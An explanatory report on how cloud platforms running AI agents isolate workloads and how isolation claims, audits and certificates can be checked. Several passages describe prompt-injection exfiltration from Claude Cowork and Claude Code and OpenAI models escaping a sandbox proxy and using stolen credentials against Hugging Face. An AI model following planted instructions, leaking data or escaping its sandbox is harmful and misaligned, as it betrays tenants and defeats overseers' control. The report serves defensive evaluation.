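# Certifying the isolation of cloud platforms that run AI agents

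## What does an agent platform promise when it says that agents are isolated?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by running code and calling tools, without a person approving each step. An agent execution platform is a cloud service that rents out the environment where the agent, or the code it writes, runs. Nobody has reviewed that code before it runs, so platforms put it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the workload (everything running inside, including the agent's own code) can read, change, use or contact. Platforms advertise these sandboxes as "isolated". Companies that want to give an agent source code or customer data have reason to ask for proof, and cloud providers usually respond with audits, certificates or signed evidence from the hardware. Platforms use "isolated" to mean several different things, so whether any of this evidence proves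 isolation depends on which meaning they intend.

Suppose an engineer at a software company gives a coding agent a ticket to work on overnight: upgrade a library, repair the tests that break and open a pull request (a proposed change for colleagues to review). The agent runs in a rented sandbox, where it downloads packages from a public registry, sends parts of the source code to a language model and pushes its changes to a code-hosting site. Commercial services can run such a job. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs each session of its AgentCore Runtime in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, for up to eight hours. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source sandbox for this kind of work and observes that the agent needs a network, credentials and a way to hand back its work, each of which is also a way to do harm. The agent can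 send data out over the network, including any key it can read, and the files it changes may include scripts that run on the next push.

Five parties have a stake in the job. The company is the tenant, a customer whose workloads share machines with other customers' workloads. The platform sells the sandbox, and an underlying cloud provider, sometimes the same firm, owns the machines. The model provider receives the prompts and any source code they contain. The fifth party is a group of third parties on the internet: the code host, package authors, the owners of any server the agent can reach, and anyone who writes text that the agent will read. An attacker can steer the agent by putting instructions in that text, which is known as prompt injection. There may also be more suppliers than the tenant notices. Dreadnode's *Sandbox isolation and network access* describes an agent platform that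 runs on another platform, E2B, so Dreadnode's customers depend on a barrier that E2B maintains.

### Four relations under one word

"Isolated" can describe any of four relations among these parties:

- Tenant from tenant: another customer's workload on the same machine cannot read or alter the company's code and data.
- Host from workload: the agent's code cannot take over the machine that runs it, or the systems with which the platform manages its machines.
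- Workload from platform operator: the platform's staff and software cannot read or change what the tenant runs.
- Outside world from workload: code in the sandbox cannot contact outside systems, or send data to them, except where someone has allowed it. This protects strangers from the agent, and it also protects the tenant from leaks.

A platform can promise some kinds of isolation and leave others to the customer. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that code in a session cannot access other customers' workloads or escape the virtual machine, which covers isolation between tenants and between the host and its workloads. It makes the customer responsible for network configuration, and it warns that any code inside the microVM can obtain the credentials of the role under which the agent runs. The customer must also match sessions to users, so if the software company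 offered its agent to its own clients, it would have to keep those clients apart.

Network access is the clearest case in which an "isolated" sandbox may be less closed than a customer expects. E2B and Vercel Sandbox both use Firecracker, AWS's microVM software, according to *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a similar sandbox for Macs. According to E2B's *Internet access*, every E2B sandbox has outbound internet access by default, and Vercel's default is unrestricted access to the public internet. Customers can turn this access off in both products, but until they do, they would be wrong to take "isolated" to mean that the sandbox cannot send their code anywhere.

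Most designs trust the operator with the workload. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which AWS engineers introduced the software, mentions that an ordinary Linux command on a host lists every microVM running there, and that AWS does not routinely give its operators access to production hosts. That restriction on access is a rule for staff, which a tenant cannot check from outside. Ghosh states outright that Tracekit Box trusts the host's administrator.

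Customers also can't tell from a service's name which boundary applies. AWS now also offers "runtime instances", in which several agents work in one shared directory, and encourages customers to combine them with microVMs (InfoQ, 2026).

### How platforms separate workloads

Programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections from the kernel, the core of an operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in whose kernel handles those calls. They also differ in their trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation guarantee to hold.

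| Technology | What workloads still share | What the tenant must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | Host kernel, and any files the policy leaves visible | Host kernel and the policy |
| Container (Docker) | Host kernel | Host kernel, container software and its configuration |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Host kernel, through a narrow set of calls | gVisor's own kernel, with the host kernel behind it |
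| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Physical machine and the host software beneath the guests | Processor, host kernel and a small virtual machine monitor |
| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | The same | The same, with a much larger monitor |
| Confidential virtual machine | The same | For secrecy of memory: the processor, its firmware and the software inside the machine |

Under process restrictions, the agent's code runs as an ordinary process, and the host's kernel refuses some of its requests, known as system calls. The untrusted code therefore interacts directly with the kernel that enforces the policy. The gVisor project's introduction for security researchers describes such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". Blocking more system calls helps, but blocking too many breaks programs. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different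 system calls, while a trivial program needs 15. A filter that allows only those 15 would break a coding agent that installs whatever its task requires.

A container has a private view of the file system, the process list and the network, and quotas on memory and processor time, but it shares the host's kernel. *Securely deploying AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, rates the strength of container isolation as dependent on setup. In the first version of Lambda, its service for running short functions, AWS relied on containers only within a customer's account and put different customers in different virtual machines. It is harder to say in general how much weaker shared-kernel designs are. *SideKernel* ranks containers below microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt, Apple's process sandbox, compares, because that depends on the attacker.

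gVisor places a second kernel, written from scratch in the memory-safe language Go, between the workload and the host. It answers the workload's system calls itself and passes none of them straight through, though it makes a limited set of its own calls to the host. An attacker would have to break gVisor's kernel and the host's, and the two share no code. The price varies with the work. Anthropic puts the overhead near zero for pure computation, at about twice the time for simple system calls, and at up to 200 times for programs that open and close many files, which is roughly what installing packages involves.

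Virtual machines go further and give the workload its own complete kernel, which the processor's virtualisation features confine. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, imitates the disk and network card. A hostile guest must get past that program or the kernel code beneath it, so the amount of code matters. QEMU, a widely used general-purpose monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines. Firecracker had about 50,000 when Agache and colleagues described it, because AWS left out whatever short cloud workloads do not need. A Firecracker microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory, which makes it practical to start a fresh machine for every session. Firecracker still depends on the Linux kernel's virtualisation code, another 120,000 lines, and on the rest of the host kernel for scheduling and storage. AWS also runs the monitor inside a "jailer" that restricts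 it to 24 system calls and 30 device-control requests, in case a guest takes it over. Ghosh discloses that Tracekit Box runs Firecracker without the jailer, so a product can truthfully advertise Firecracker and still lack this protection.

Full virtual machines imitate a more complete computer than microVMs do, and QEMU emulates over 40 devices. They separate workloads by the same means as microVMs but expose more code to the guest, so the word "full" does not imply that they are safer. gVisor's *Security Model* cautions against assuming that virtualisation hardware by itself makes a system more or less secure.

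In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts memory with a key that the host's software cannot read. This is the only design in the table meant to isolate the workload from the platform operator, and it requires the tenant to trust the processor's maker instead of the operator.

Whatever the design, tenants usually share physical processors, and a workload can sometimes infer a neighbour's data from the timing of shared caches. Such leaks are called side channels. Agache and colleagues argue that no single layer can stop them all. For Lambda, AWS switches off the feature that lets two programs run on one processor core at once, and it stops hosts from merging identical pages of memory. gVisor leaves protection against side channels to the host. Isolation between tenants therefore depends partly on host settings that the tenants never see. AWS set a target of 10 per cent for Firecracker's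 overhead but had no numerical target for isolation, which its engineers said remained "stubbornly qualitative".

### What the compute boundary leaves open

None of these barriers controls where a workload can send data, so a microVM with a network card could still send stolen source code to an outside server. Egress control restricts which outside destinations a workload can contact. In one common arrangement, which Anthropic recommends for microVMs, the machine has no external network interface and only a single channel to a proxy on the host. The proxy checks each destination against an allowlist and adds credentials to approved requests. This makes the proxy part of the trusted computing base for the boundary between the workload and the outside world, although a flaw in its allowlist would not by itself give one tenant access to another's memory.

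Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three designs. Code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container that lasts one session. The concerns there are the usual ones for a cloud service, protecting the infrastructure and keeping tenants apart. Claude Code runs on the developer's machine under Seatbelt or bubblewrap, with network access off by default. Claude Cowork, which is for office workers, first ran inside a virtual machine on the user's desktop, with credentials kept outside it in the host's keychain. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop out of the virtual machine because any startup failure froze the product, but code still runs inside it.

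The most instructive failure occurred in Cowork, the product with the strongest compute boundary of the three. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file service. The egress proxy checked the destination and allowed the upload to the attacker's account, because Cowork cannot work without access to Anthropic's API. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. Its engineers now treat an allowlist entry as permission to use every function behind that address, and a new proxy passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

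In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine steps, instructions to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the legitimate user, the model's safeguards had nothing suspicious to detect. A file boundary around the credentials or a block on the outgoing request would have prevented the leak.

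Anthropic concludes that the standard components (hypervisors, gVisor, system-call filters) held, while the proxy it built itself failed. A company's report on its own products is better evidence of the failures it admits than of the absence of others. But the pattern is plausible, since many attackers and researchers have tested the standard components and few have tested any one firm's proxy. A tenant can therefore learn a great deal about Firecracker and still know little about the proxy that protects its outbound data.

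The overnight job has the same exposure because it must reach a package registry, a model provider and a code-hosting site. If the agent followed malicious instructions in a dependency's file, it could push the company's source to an attacker's repository on that same site, whose address would be on the allowlist. Even looking up a domain name can carry data out, so Ghosh's design resolves names on the host.

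Credentials need separate treatment too. If the proxy holds the key and inserts it into requests, the agent never sees the key and cannot leak it. But the agent can still misuse the key while the job runs, by making requests that the proxy will authenticate. Ghosh acknowledges that Tracekit Box has this limitation, since it controls whom the agent may contact but does not check what the agent sends them.

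How much the kernel boundary matters relative to these controls depends on the setting. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team, makes egress control mandatory but only recommends a separate kernel and the injection of secrets from outside. It mainly addresses developers' own machines, where there is no neighbouring tenant to protect. A shared cloud needs egress control just as much as those machines do, and it needs a separate kernel more than the guidance's ranking suggests.

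### Claims, evidence and the word "attestation"

For certification, a claim is a statement about the platform that could be false, such as "Code in one customer's sandbox cannot read another customer's memory." The phrase "secure, isolated sandboxes" hardly qualifies. An isolation guarantee is more exact than a claim, because it specifies which interactions cannot occur, the boundary they would have to cross, the adversary and the assumptions. Ghosh comes close to this form with Tracekit Box: every outbound connection requires a decision before it opens. This assumes that the agent is hostile, the host is honest and the agent cannot reach the signing component.

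Sound evidence may support less than a reader assumes. For example, Tracekit Box produces a signed record of each job. A successful check of that record shows that nobody has altered it, but Ghosh warns that it does not show that the job was correct or harmless.

Cloud customers most often receive evidence as an audit report, typically a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant or assessor gives an opinion on an organisation's controls (its procedures and technical safeguards). A certificate is a statement by an accredited or official body that a product, service or management system meets a standard. Platforms most readily cite ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management. Remote attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software a distant machine has loaded.

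The last term is ambiguous because accountants also call the work behind a SOC 2 report an "attestation". The accountants give an opinion about an organisation based on professional judgement, whereas the hardware signs a statement about one machine with a key that the customer can trace to the manufacturer. A platform that offers "attestation on request" might mean either. For the company with the overnight agent, the accountants' opinion could be evidence of whether the platform reviews changes to its network rules, and the hardware's signature could be evidence of which software its sandbox started with.

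## How can an isolation claim be written so that it can be checked?

A platform that advertises "hardware-level isolation" probably runs each workload in its own virtual machine. The phrase doesn't specify whether the platform's staff can read the workload, whether the workload can contact the internet, or whether all of the platform's products work this way. If a customer's source code leaked, the customer could not show from the phrase alone that the platform had broken a promise. A checkable claim needs seven parts, and the table shows them for one reading of the phrase.

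| Part | Question | One reading of "hardware-level isolation" |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where is the barrier? | The virtual machine around each session |
| Forbidden interaction | What cannot cross it? | Reading or changing another tenant's memory or files |
| Adversary | Who might try, and with what powers? | Another tenant with administrator rights inside its own virtual machine |
| Configuration | Which product, version and settings? | Standard sandboxes, release 12, default settings |
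| Assumptions | What must be true for the claim to hold? | The processor works as its maker documents |
| Evidence | What can the customer examine? | An outside tester's report on release 12 |
| Period of validity | When does the claim lapse? | After 90 days, or when the host software changes |

The rewritten claim covers only isolation between tenants, so it is narrower than the slogan appears to be. But someone could refute it, for example by opening two accounts and reading one account's files from the other's sandbox.

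Assumptions need particular scrutiny because a provider can use them to excuse failures. If the claim assumed that the host's kernel had no exploitable flaw, an escape through the kernel would break the assumption and leave the claim technically true. Under the version in the table, the provider is responsible for the kernel and the virtual machine monitor but not for a faulty processor.

The configuration matters because one name can cover several barriers. Kubernetes' *Build Agents in a Safer Environment* advertises a "fully isolated environment" for agents on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines. Users choose the barrier, with options including gVisor, which adds a second kernel in software, and Kata Containers, which gives each workload a virtual machine. Settings also change over time. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the documentation for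 a toolkit that gives agents an "isolated" workspace, defaults may change while the product is in beta, so a customer could learn little about next month's sandbox from a claim with no end date.

Evidence is sometimes just the provider's own claim in another form. LatticeFlow's *execution sandbox claude managed agent*, an automated evaluation of agents on Anthropic's platform, gives full marks for containing administrator rights and file access whenever the environment's type is "cloud", because Anthropic enforces the boundary. If the customer hosts the environment, the evaluation stops with an error, because verifying the isolation would take a penetration test. Verifying it on Anthropic's servers would presumably take one too, so the full marks are based on trust in Anthropic rather than observation of the barrier.

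### A specimen claim

Suppose a company rents out microVMs for agents and publishes an isolation claim. The claim covers release 12 of the sandbox, with the egress allowlist switched on and the processor set to encrypt each microVM's memory. It assumes that the processor and its firmware work as their manufacturer's documentation describes. It expires after 90 days, or sooner if the company changes the host kernel, the virtual machine monitor or the egress proxy. The adversary in every clause except the fifth controls all the code inside a sandbox, has administrator rights there and can rent more sandboxes on the same machine. The adversary in the fifth clause is a platform employee with administrator rights on the host.

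1. The workload cannot read or alter another tenant's data.
2. The workload cannot run code on the host.
3. The workload cannot reach any outside destination that is missing from the tenant's allowlist.
4. The workload cannot obtain long-lived credentials, meaning any key or token that works for more than an hour.
5. The platform's operator cannot read the workload, in memory or on disk.
6. The tenant can stop the workload within 60 seconds, whatever the workload does.
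7. The workload leaves a log of its network requests, which it cannot alter or delete.

Clause 5 is more than most platforms offer, but it is deliberately narrow because a proxy that adds credentials to requests must be able to read them. Source code on its way to a model provider may therefore pass through the operator's software in readable form. Clause 7 is also narrow, because the proxy on the host can record network requests but not every command. A record of every command would have to come from software inside the microVM, where the adversary has administrator rights and could falsify it.

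Even if all seven clauses are true, the overnight coding agent could still leak the company's source code through the code-hosting site, which is on the allowlist. The clauses also don't rule out another tenant slowing the job down by using up the machine's resources.

The company still has to supply separate evidence for each clause. A tester inside a sandbox can try to reach an unlisted destination, but can't observe whether an employee is reading the sandbox's disk.

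### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

Until platforms publish claims in this form, buyers have to compare products on whatever the makers disclose. In March 2026 George Fahmy, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposed a common scale for doing so. He divides a sandbox into seven layers of defence. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4, for how hard the control is to bypass, and a granularity from 0 to 3, for how finely it discriminates. The row of scores is the product's fingerprint. (Separate tags record which operating system and infrastructure the product needs.) This is E2B's fingerprint, with strength before the point and granularity after it:

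| Layer | Question | E2B | Clause of the specimen claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | 4.1 | 1 and 2 |
| 2. Resource limits | Can it exhaust processor, memory or disk? | 4.2 | None |
| 3. Filesystem | What can it read, write and delete? | 4.1 | 1 |
| 4. Network | What can it contact? | 2.2 | 3 |
| 5. Credentials | Can it see or leak secrets? | 1.1 | 4 |
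| 6. Action governance | Can it perform destructive operations? | Not addressed | None |
| 7. Observability | Can anyone see what it did? | 1.1 | 7 |

The project's scoring rules, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, define each level. For the network, level 0 means nothing restricts the agent. At 1, the sandbox directs programs to a proxy, but the agent can bypass it by opening its own connection. At 2, software outside the agent's control forces all traffic through a filter, which the operator can reconfigure. At 3, the kernel enforces rules that nobody can loosen during the session. At 4, the sandbox has no network interface. Granularity runs from an on/off switch (1) through a list of permitted addresses (2) to rules about the content of each request (3), which might let an agent fetch records but not delete them.

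From these scores the rules derive a rating for each of seven threats. One is data exfiltration, in which the agent reads sensitive data and sends it out. A product has "addressed" this threat only if its filesystem, network and credentials layers each have a strength of at least 2. E2B has 4, 2 and 1:

min(4, 2, 1) = 1, which is less than 2

E2B therefore fails despite its high filesystem score, because the agent can read any secrets that the customer supplies as environment variables (settings that programs in the sandbox can look up).

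The official rating for this result is "partial", which is nearly uninformative because a product gets it as soon as any one of the three layers reaches 2. E2B's network scores 2 because fingerprints record what a customer can configure, even though E2B leaves the network open by default. At the default setting, the scores would be 4, 0 and 1, and the rating would still be "partial". Yet Fahmy calls a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable keys the most common setup and "a false sense of security".

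A product can pass and still leak. Claude Cowork had a virtual machine, an allowlist and a separate store for credentials, so it would probably have scored at least 2 on all three layers when an outsider showed how to extract files from it. The threshold in the threat rules depends only on strength and ignores granularity, which would have distinguished Anthropic's first proxy from its stricter replacement.

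The scores also describe types of mechanism more than particular products. Firecracker gets a 4 for compute isolation with or without the jailer that AWS runs around it. An interpreter inside the host's own process can also get a 4, although according to the rules a memory bug in it would expose the host. A microVM and a confidential virtual machine both get a 4, so the scale cannot express clause 5. The scores rank controls without measuring the distance between them, so a 4 is not twice as strong as a 2, and an average of the seven scores would be meaningless.

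Fahmy found no product that covers all seven layers well, so he recommends stacking products and taking the higher strength at each layer. His first example adds Warden, a policy tool from the company Stakpak, to E2B. Credentials rise from 1 to 2, and the combination passes the exfiltration test with 4, 2 and 2. (Stakpak's agent is among the featured projects on Fahmy's own site, so he may have an interest in the example.)

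Taking the maximum assumes that the products do not undermine each other. If the customer kept passing keys through E2B's environment variables, the agent could read them despite Warden's protection. If Warden ran beside the agent in the same microVM, an agent with administrator rights might switch it off. The combined fingerprint is a prediction that someone would have to confirm by testing the combined system.

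Most of the single-product scores are untested too. Fahmy's first version, which he marked as pending community review, covers 26 products. The rules distinguish scores based on hands-on testing, source code, official documentation or inference, and treat any score based only on documents or code as preliminary. Coder's chief executive observes in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that nearly every entry was inferred from documentation. The project supplies a program that probes a sandbox from inside, which could replace some of these inferences with observations.

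### How the weakest evidence limits a claim

A strength of 4 says little if its only basis is a vendor's web page, so the evidence needs a grade of its own. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, provide a way to assign one. They work at Fujitsu Research of Europe, and their subject is the environments in which developers test AI systems before deployment, including robots and industrial controllers. They describe such an environment by eight components:

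S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

In a test of the overnight coding agent, these could be:

- U, the system under test: the coding agent.
- E, the environment: copies of the code repository and the package registry.
- B, the boundary: the microVM and the egress proxy.
- C, the controllable inputs: the tickets and malicious packages that testers can present.
- M, the monitors: the software that records commands and connections.
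- I, the interventions: the means of stopping the agent.
- A, the artefacts: the logs, version numbers and settings that the testers preserve.
- R, the residual risk: whatever the test leaves open, such as attacks that nobody tried.

Singh and colleagues separate the property that testers observed, P, from the conclusion about real use, D. P might be that the agent contacted no unlisted address in 500 test jobs, and D that it cannot do so in any customer's job. Inferring D from P requires assumptions, for example that the test network resembled the real one, that the 500 jobs included the relevant attacks and that the monitors would have caught a leak. Stating these assumptions shows reviewers where to look for a counterexample.

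The evidence for D then gets a grade of absent, weak, moderate or strong on each of fifteen dimensions. Some, such as the realism of sensors and motors, matter only for machines in the physical world. Those that also apply to cloud platforms include containment, observability, reproducibility, realism of the network, use of deliberate attacks, openness to audit, and transfer from the test to real conditions. Evidence of containment is strong only if someone has tested both the boundary and the means of intervention. If the boundary is documented and plausible but the testing is incomplete, the grade is moderate. Unclear evidence counts as absent.

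A claim can have no better support than the weakest dimension it needs:

L(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D)

Here e(d) is the grade on dimension d, and Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the claim. The exfiltration test in Fahmy's taxonomy also takes a minimum, but it does so over the strength of controls, whereas this rule does so over the evidence. If documentation were the only evidence for a microVM with a strength of 4, the evidence of containment would be moderate at best.

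One of the paper's worked examples concerns tool-using agents tested on WebArena and ToolSandbox, where they operate self-hosted websites and simulated tools. Suppose an agent completes most of the tasks, and its developer concludes that it can safely use real accounts. Complete recordings of fixed versions of the tasks can give strong evidence on observability and reproducibility. If the tests omitted prompt injection and irreversible actions, the evidence on attacks and on transfer to real consequences is weak. The tests don't examine whether permission controls would contain an agent with real accounts, so evidence of containment is absent. The developer's conclusion gets the lowest of these grades, so it has no support, however many tasks the agent completed. The tests support only the narrower claim that the agent can complete these tasks with the powers it had in the sandbox.

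The paper does not cover cloud platforms, where the customer doubts the boundary B and treats the agent U as the attacker, but the logic of its rule still applies. For example, clause 3 of the specimen claim concerns unlisted destinations. If the company's proxy blocked everything its testers tried and the testers kept full records, containment and observability might be strong. But if the testers worked on a trial network whose routing rules differed from those on the network customers use, transfer is weak, and so is the support for the clause. Comparing the two networks might raise the grade, but another thousand attempts on the trial network would not.

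The result depends heavily on who chooses the set Rel(D). Singh and colleagues want assessors to derive it from the claim's hazards, the likely attacks and the applicable standards, and they forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. A platform operator grading its own claim would have a reason to drop one. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades in the paper themselves, and their worked examples describe hypothetical configurations and report no new experiments. The minimum does not measure the probability that a sandbox will fail. The rule can show that a claim lacks support, but strong grades throughout would not prove the claim, since controls that work separately can fail in combination.

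### The case for a rough scale

Coder's chief executive accepts that fingerprints are hard to trust as long as most of them are based on documentation. He defends the taxonomy because none of the threat catalogues and governance frameworks he examined scores a single sandbox part by part. To try out the scale, he used public disclosures to fingerprint the environment from which OpenAI's models escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

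He could not score three of the seven layers because the disclosures described the compute barrier as "highly isolated" without naming a mechanism and did not cover resource limits or the filesystem. He scored the network 2 because the only permitted exit was a proxy, which the models broke through using a previously unknown flaw. Credentials looked like 0 or 1, since the models used stolen ones to move into Hugging Face's systems. Action governance was also 0 or 1, because OpenAI had deliberately removed the guardrails to measure what the models could do. He called observability partial and gave it no number, because logs existed but nobody quickly connected Hugging Face's detection of the intrusion with OpenAI's own records.

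He concludes in TechRadar that nobody can mark data exfiltration as addressed, because OpenAI did not disclose the inputs. But his provisional scores are enough to determine the rating. With the network at 2 and credentials below 2, the rules give "partial" whatever the filesystem's score, so an environment that had already failed would get the same rating as E2B.

The blanks in the fingerprint are more useful than the rating of "highly isolated" because they give a customer specific questions to ask, such as whose kernel handles the agent's system calls when the compute score is blank, or which files the agent can see when the filesystem score is. The exercise also revealed two gaps in the taxonomy. No layer covers stopping an agent and replacing its credentials after containment has failed, which is the subject of clause 6. The observability layer scores the log but not how soon an alert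 reaches a person. Clause 7 has the same weakness, since a log that nobody can alter may still go unread for days.

A rough scale can be good enough for a shortlist. The company with the overnight job, for example, could reject any platform whose credentials layer scores 1. The scale is not enough for a certificate, because two platforms with identical fingerprints can differ in the code and settings that determine whether clauses 1 and 2 are true.

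## What do SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates say about isolation?

SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, the proof that agent platforms offer most readily, mostly cover how a company manages security. Neither standard requires a microVM or any minimum strength for the barrier between tenants, and neither requires anyone to test that barrier by attacking it. A SOC 2 report can still contain useful evidence about isolation if the company has a written control for it that the auditor tested. A customer has to read the report to find out, because the badge on the company's website doesn't show whether the report includes that evidence.

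### How an accountant produces a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports. A company first describes the system the report will cover, including its services, software, staff and procedures. It also lists the promises it has made to customers, called service commitments, and the controls it uses to keep them. An independent accountant tests those controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, then gives an opinion on whether they provided reasonable assurance that the company would meet its commitments.

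In a Type I report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type II is better evidence for a sandbox because a host with the right settings in March may have different ones by June.

AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) combine 17 general principles of internal control with further criteria on technology. Four of the criteria on access come closest to isolation:

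- CC6.1: the company protects its information with access-control software, infrastructure and architecture. A control on tenant separation would normally go here.
- CC6.6: the company defends against threats from outside the system's boundary, for example with firewalls.
- CC6.7: the company restricts who can transmit, move or remove information.
- CC6.8: the company prevents or detects unauthorised and malicious software.

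CC6.6 and CC6.8 are hard to apply to agent platforms. CC6.6 covers threats from outside the system's boundary, but a hostile workload on an agent platform already runs inside it. CC6.8 covers unauthorized or malicious software, and the platform's business is running code that nobody has reviewed. The company and its accountant have to decide how the criteria apply, perhaps by treating each sandbox as outside the boundary.

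None of the four criteria names a technology. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) explains that the AICPA's document does not define the controls. The AICPA does offer "points of focus" under each criterion. It revised these points in 2022 without changing the criteria. The revised points on access encourage companies to consider their whole architecture, including infrastructure and service accounts, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). But points of focus are only considerations that could apply, according to the audit firm AAFCPAs (2023). A platform that used ordinary containers and one that used confidential virtual machines could both meet CC6.1.

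In a SOC 2 audit, the accountant judges a company's controls largely against the company's own promises. BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* ties the report to the company's service commitments and system requirements. A container may be enough if the company promises "industry-standard safeguards", but if it promises that no workload can read another tenant's data, the accountant has to ask whether the controls are adequate for that. Companies have a reason to promise vaguely, because a precise promise leads to a more demanding audit.

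### What the scope leaves out

AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023) lets a company apply the criteria to its whole organisation or only part of it, such as a division. For sandboxes, it matters whether the audit covers the machines that run customers' code. *Sandbox provider security assessment*, a checklist from Blaxel, which sells sandboxes, warns that the audit may cover only the control plane, the software that creates and manages the sandboxes. The warning is sound, because the company decides which of its services to have audited. But the AICPA also has criteria for the system description, and an accountant should not give a clean opinion on a misleading one, so Blaxel goes too far in claiming that the description covers only what the vendor chooses to describe.

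Most agent platforms also rent machines from a larger cloud provider. Usually the report "carves out" that provider, which means the description names the provider and its functions, but the accountant doesn't test its controls. The alternative is the inclusive method, in which the accountant also tests the provider's controls, but this requires the provider's cooperation. According to E2B's *Security and compliance*, its managed sandboxes run on Google Cloud. If E2B's audit report carves out Google, a customer would need Google's own audit report for the buildings and physical machines.

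Finally, a report lists controls that customers must operate themselves. On a platform with open internet access by default, one of these might be switching on the allowlist. If the company with the overnight coding agent forgot, its source code could leak to any address, and the platform's audit would show no failure.

The scope of an audit can differ between customers of the same platform. Some of E2B's customers run its sandboxes in their own cloud accounts. E2B states that for these customers, its SOC 2 report covers its software and control plane, while the cloud account remains the customer's responsibility.

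### Reading a report

Suppose the company with the overnight agent is considering Corral, an invented sandbox provider that advertises "a dedicated microVM for every session". In October 2026 the company signs a confidentiality agreement and receives Corral's Type II report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026.

| Part of the report | What it contains | Value as evidence of isolation |
|---|---|---|
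| Accountant's opinion | A clean opinion that carves out the underlying cloud | The accountant found no failing serious enough to qualify the opinion |
| Management's statement | Corral vouches for its own description and controls | Corral's word |
| System description | Standard sandboxes run in Firecracker microVMs | Shows which product the audit covers |
| Controls, tests and results | Each control, what the accountant did and any exceptions | The only independent test results |
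| Other information | Corral's plans and its replies to exceptions | None, since the accountant did not audit it |

The microVM claim appears in the system description, but only for standard sandboxes. Corral also sells sandboxes with graphics processors, which run in containers. It left these out of the audit, which someone who saw only the badge would not know.

The fourth part repeats the claim as a control under CC6.1: "The scheduler starts each customer session in its own microVM." The accountant inspected the settings on 25 of Corral's 900 hosts and noted no exceptions. This is evidence that Corral uses microVMs, but it does not show that a microVM would hold a determined attacker, because the accountant read settings and did not try to escape. The company also would not learn whether Corral runs Firecracker inside its protective jailer, unless the control mentions it.

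The sample also limits what the company can infer. If 45 of the 900 hosts, or 5 per cent, had the wrong settings, the chance that a random sample of 25 would miss all of them is:

(855/900) × (854/899) × … × (831/876) ≈ 0.27

Accountants may not need a large sample if one program configures every host. They may check the program once and then test whether Corral controls changes to it. Their conclusion then depends on the change records as well as the settings.

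Another control requires Corral to install critical patches on its hosts within 14 days. The accountant selected 25 patches and found that two had taken more than a month. The opinion can still be clean if the accountant judges that Corral met the criterion overall. These two exceptions are more informative than the opinion for clause 2 of the specimen claim, which rules out running code on the host, because an agent might have had a known flaw to exploit until each patch was installed.

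Corral also has a control that requires a yearly penetration test, in which hired specialists attack the system. The accountant obtained the testers' report and confirmed that Corral had fixed the problems they found. The testers had attacked only Corral's website and programming interface and never ran hostile code in a sandbox, but the control still passes because it doesn't specify a target. For this reason, Blaxel advises buyers to ask for penetration tests that specifically target the sandbox boundary.

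According to the report, Corral limits administrator rights to 12 engineers and reviews the list each quarter. This supports a claim that few employees could read a customer's workload, but not the stronger claim in clause 5 that no employee can. The report doesn't cover clause 6 because Corral has no control for stopping a runaway sandbox, and no criterion sets a time limit for stopping one.

By October the tests are also more than three months old. Corral supplies a bridge letter, which is its own statement about the time since the audit period ended. Suppose Corral discloses in the letter that it replaced its egress proxy in August. Under the specimen claim, that change would have ended the guarantee at once. The SOC 2 report has no such rule, and Corral can keep sharing it until the next one is ready.

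### ISO/IEC 27001 and the cloud controls

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a company's management system, which is the process it uses to identify risks to its information, choose controls, check that they work and correct them. A certification body audits this process and issues the certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. The current edition of the standard dates from 2022.

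The company also has to write a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, whether it has implemented them, and its reasons for leaving out any of the 93 controls in the standard's annex. A platform might identify escape from a sandbox as a risk, conclude that containers reduce it enough, and formally accept the remaining risk. An auditor could question that reasoning, but the standard would not require the platform to switch to microVMs. The certificate is usually a page or two long and gives the scope in a sentence. It contains no test results, so a customer learns less from it than from a full SOC 2 report.

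ISO/IEC 27017 adds guidance for cloud services. A second edition replaced the 2015 text in the summer of 2026. According to IsecT's reference page *ISO/IEC 27017* (2026), the standard has four cloud-specific controls. Control 8.35, "Segregation in virtual computing environments", covers keeping tenants apart and protecting the provider's platform from them, which are the subjects of clauses 1 and 2.

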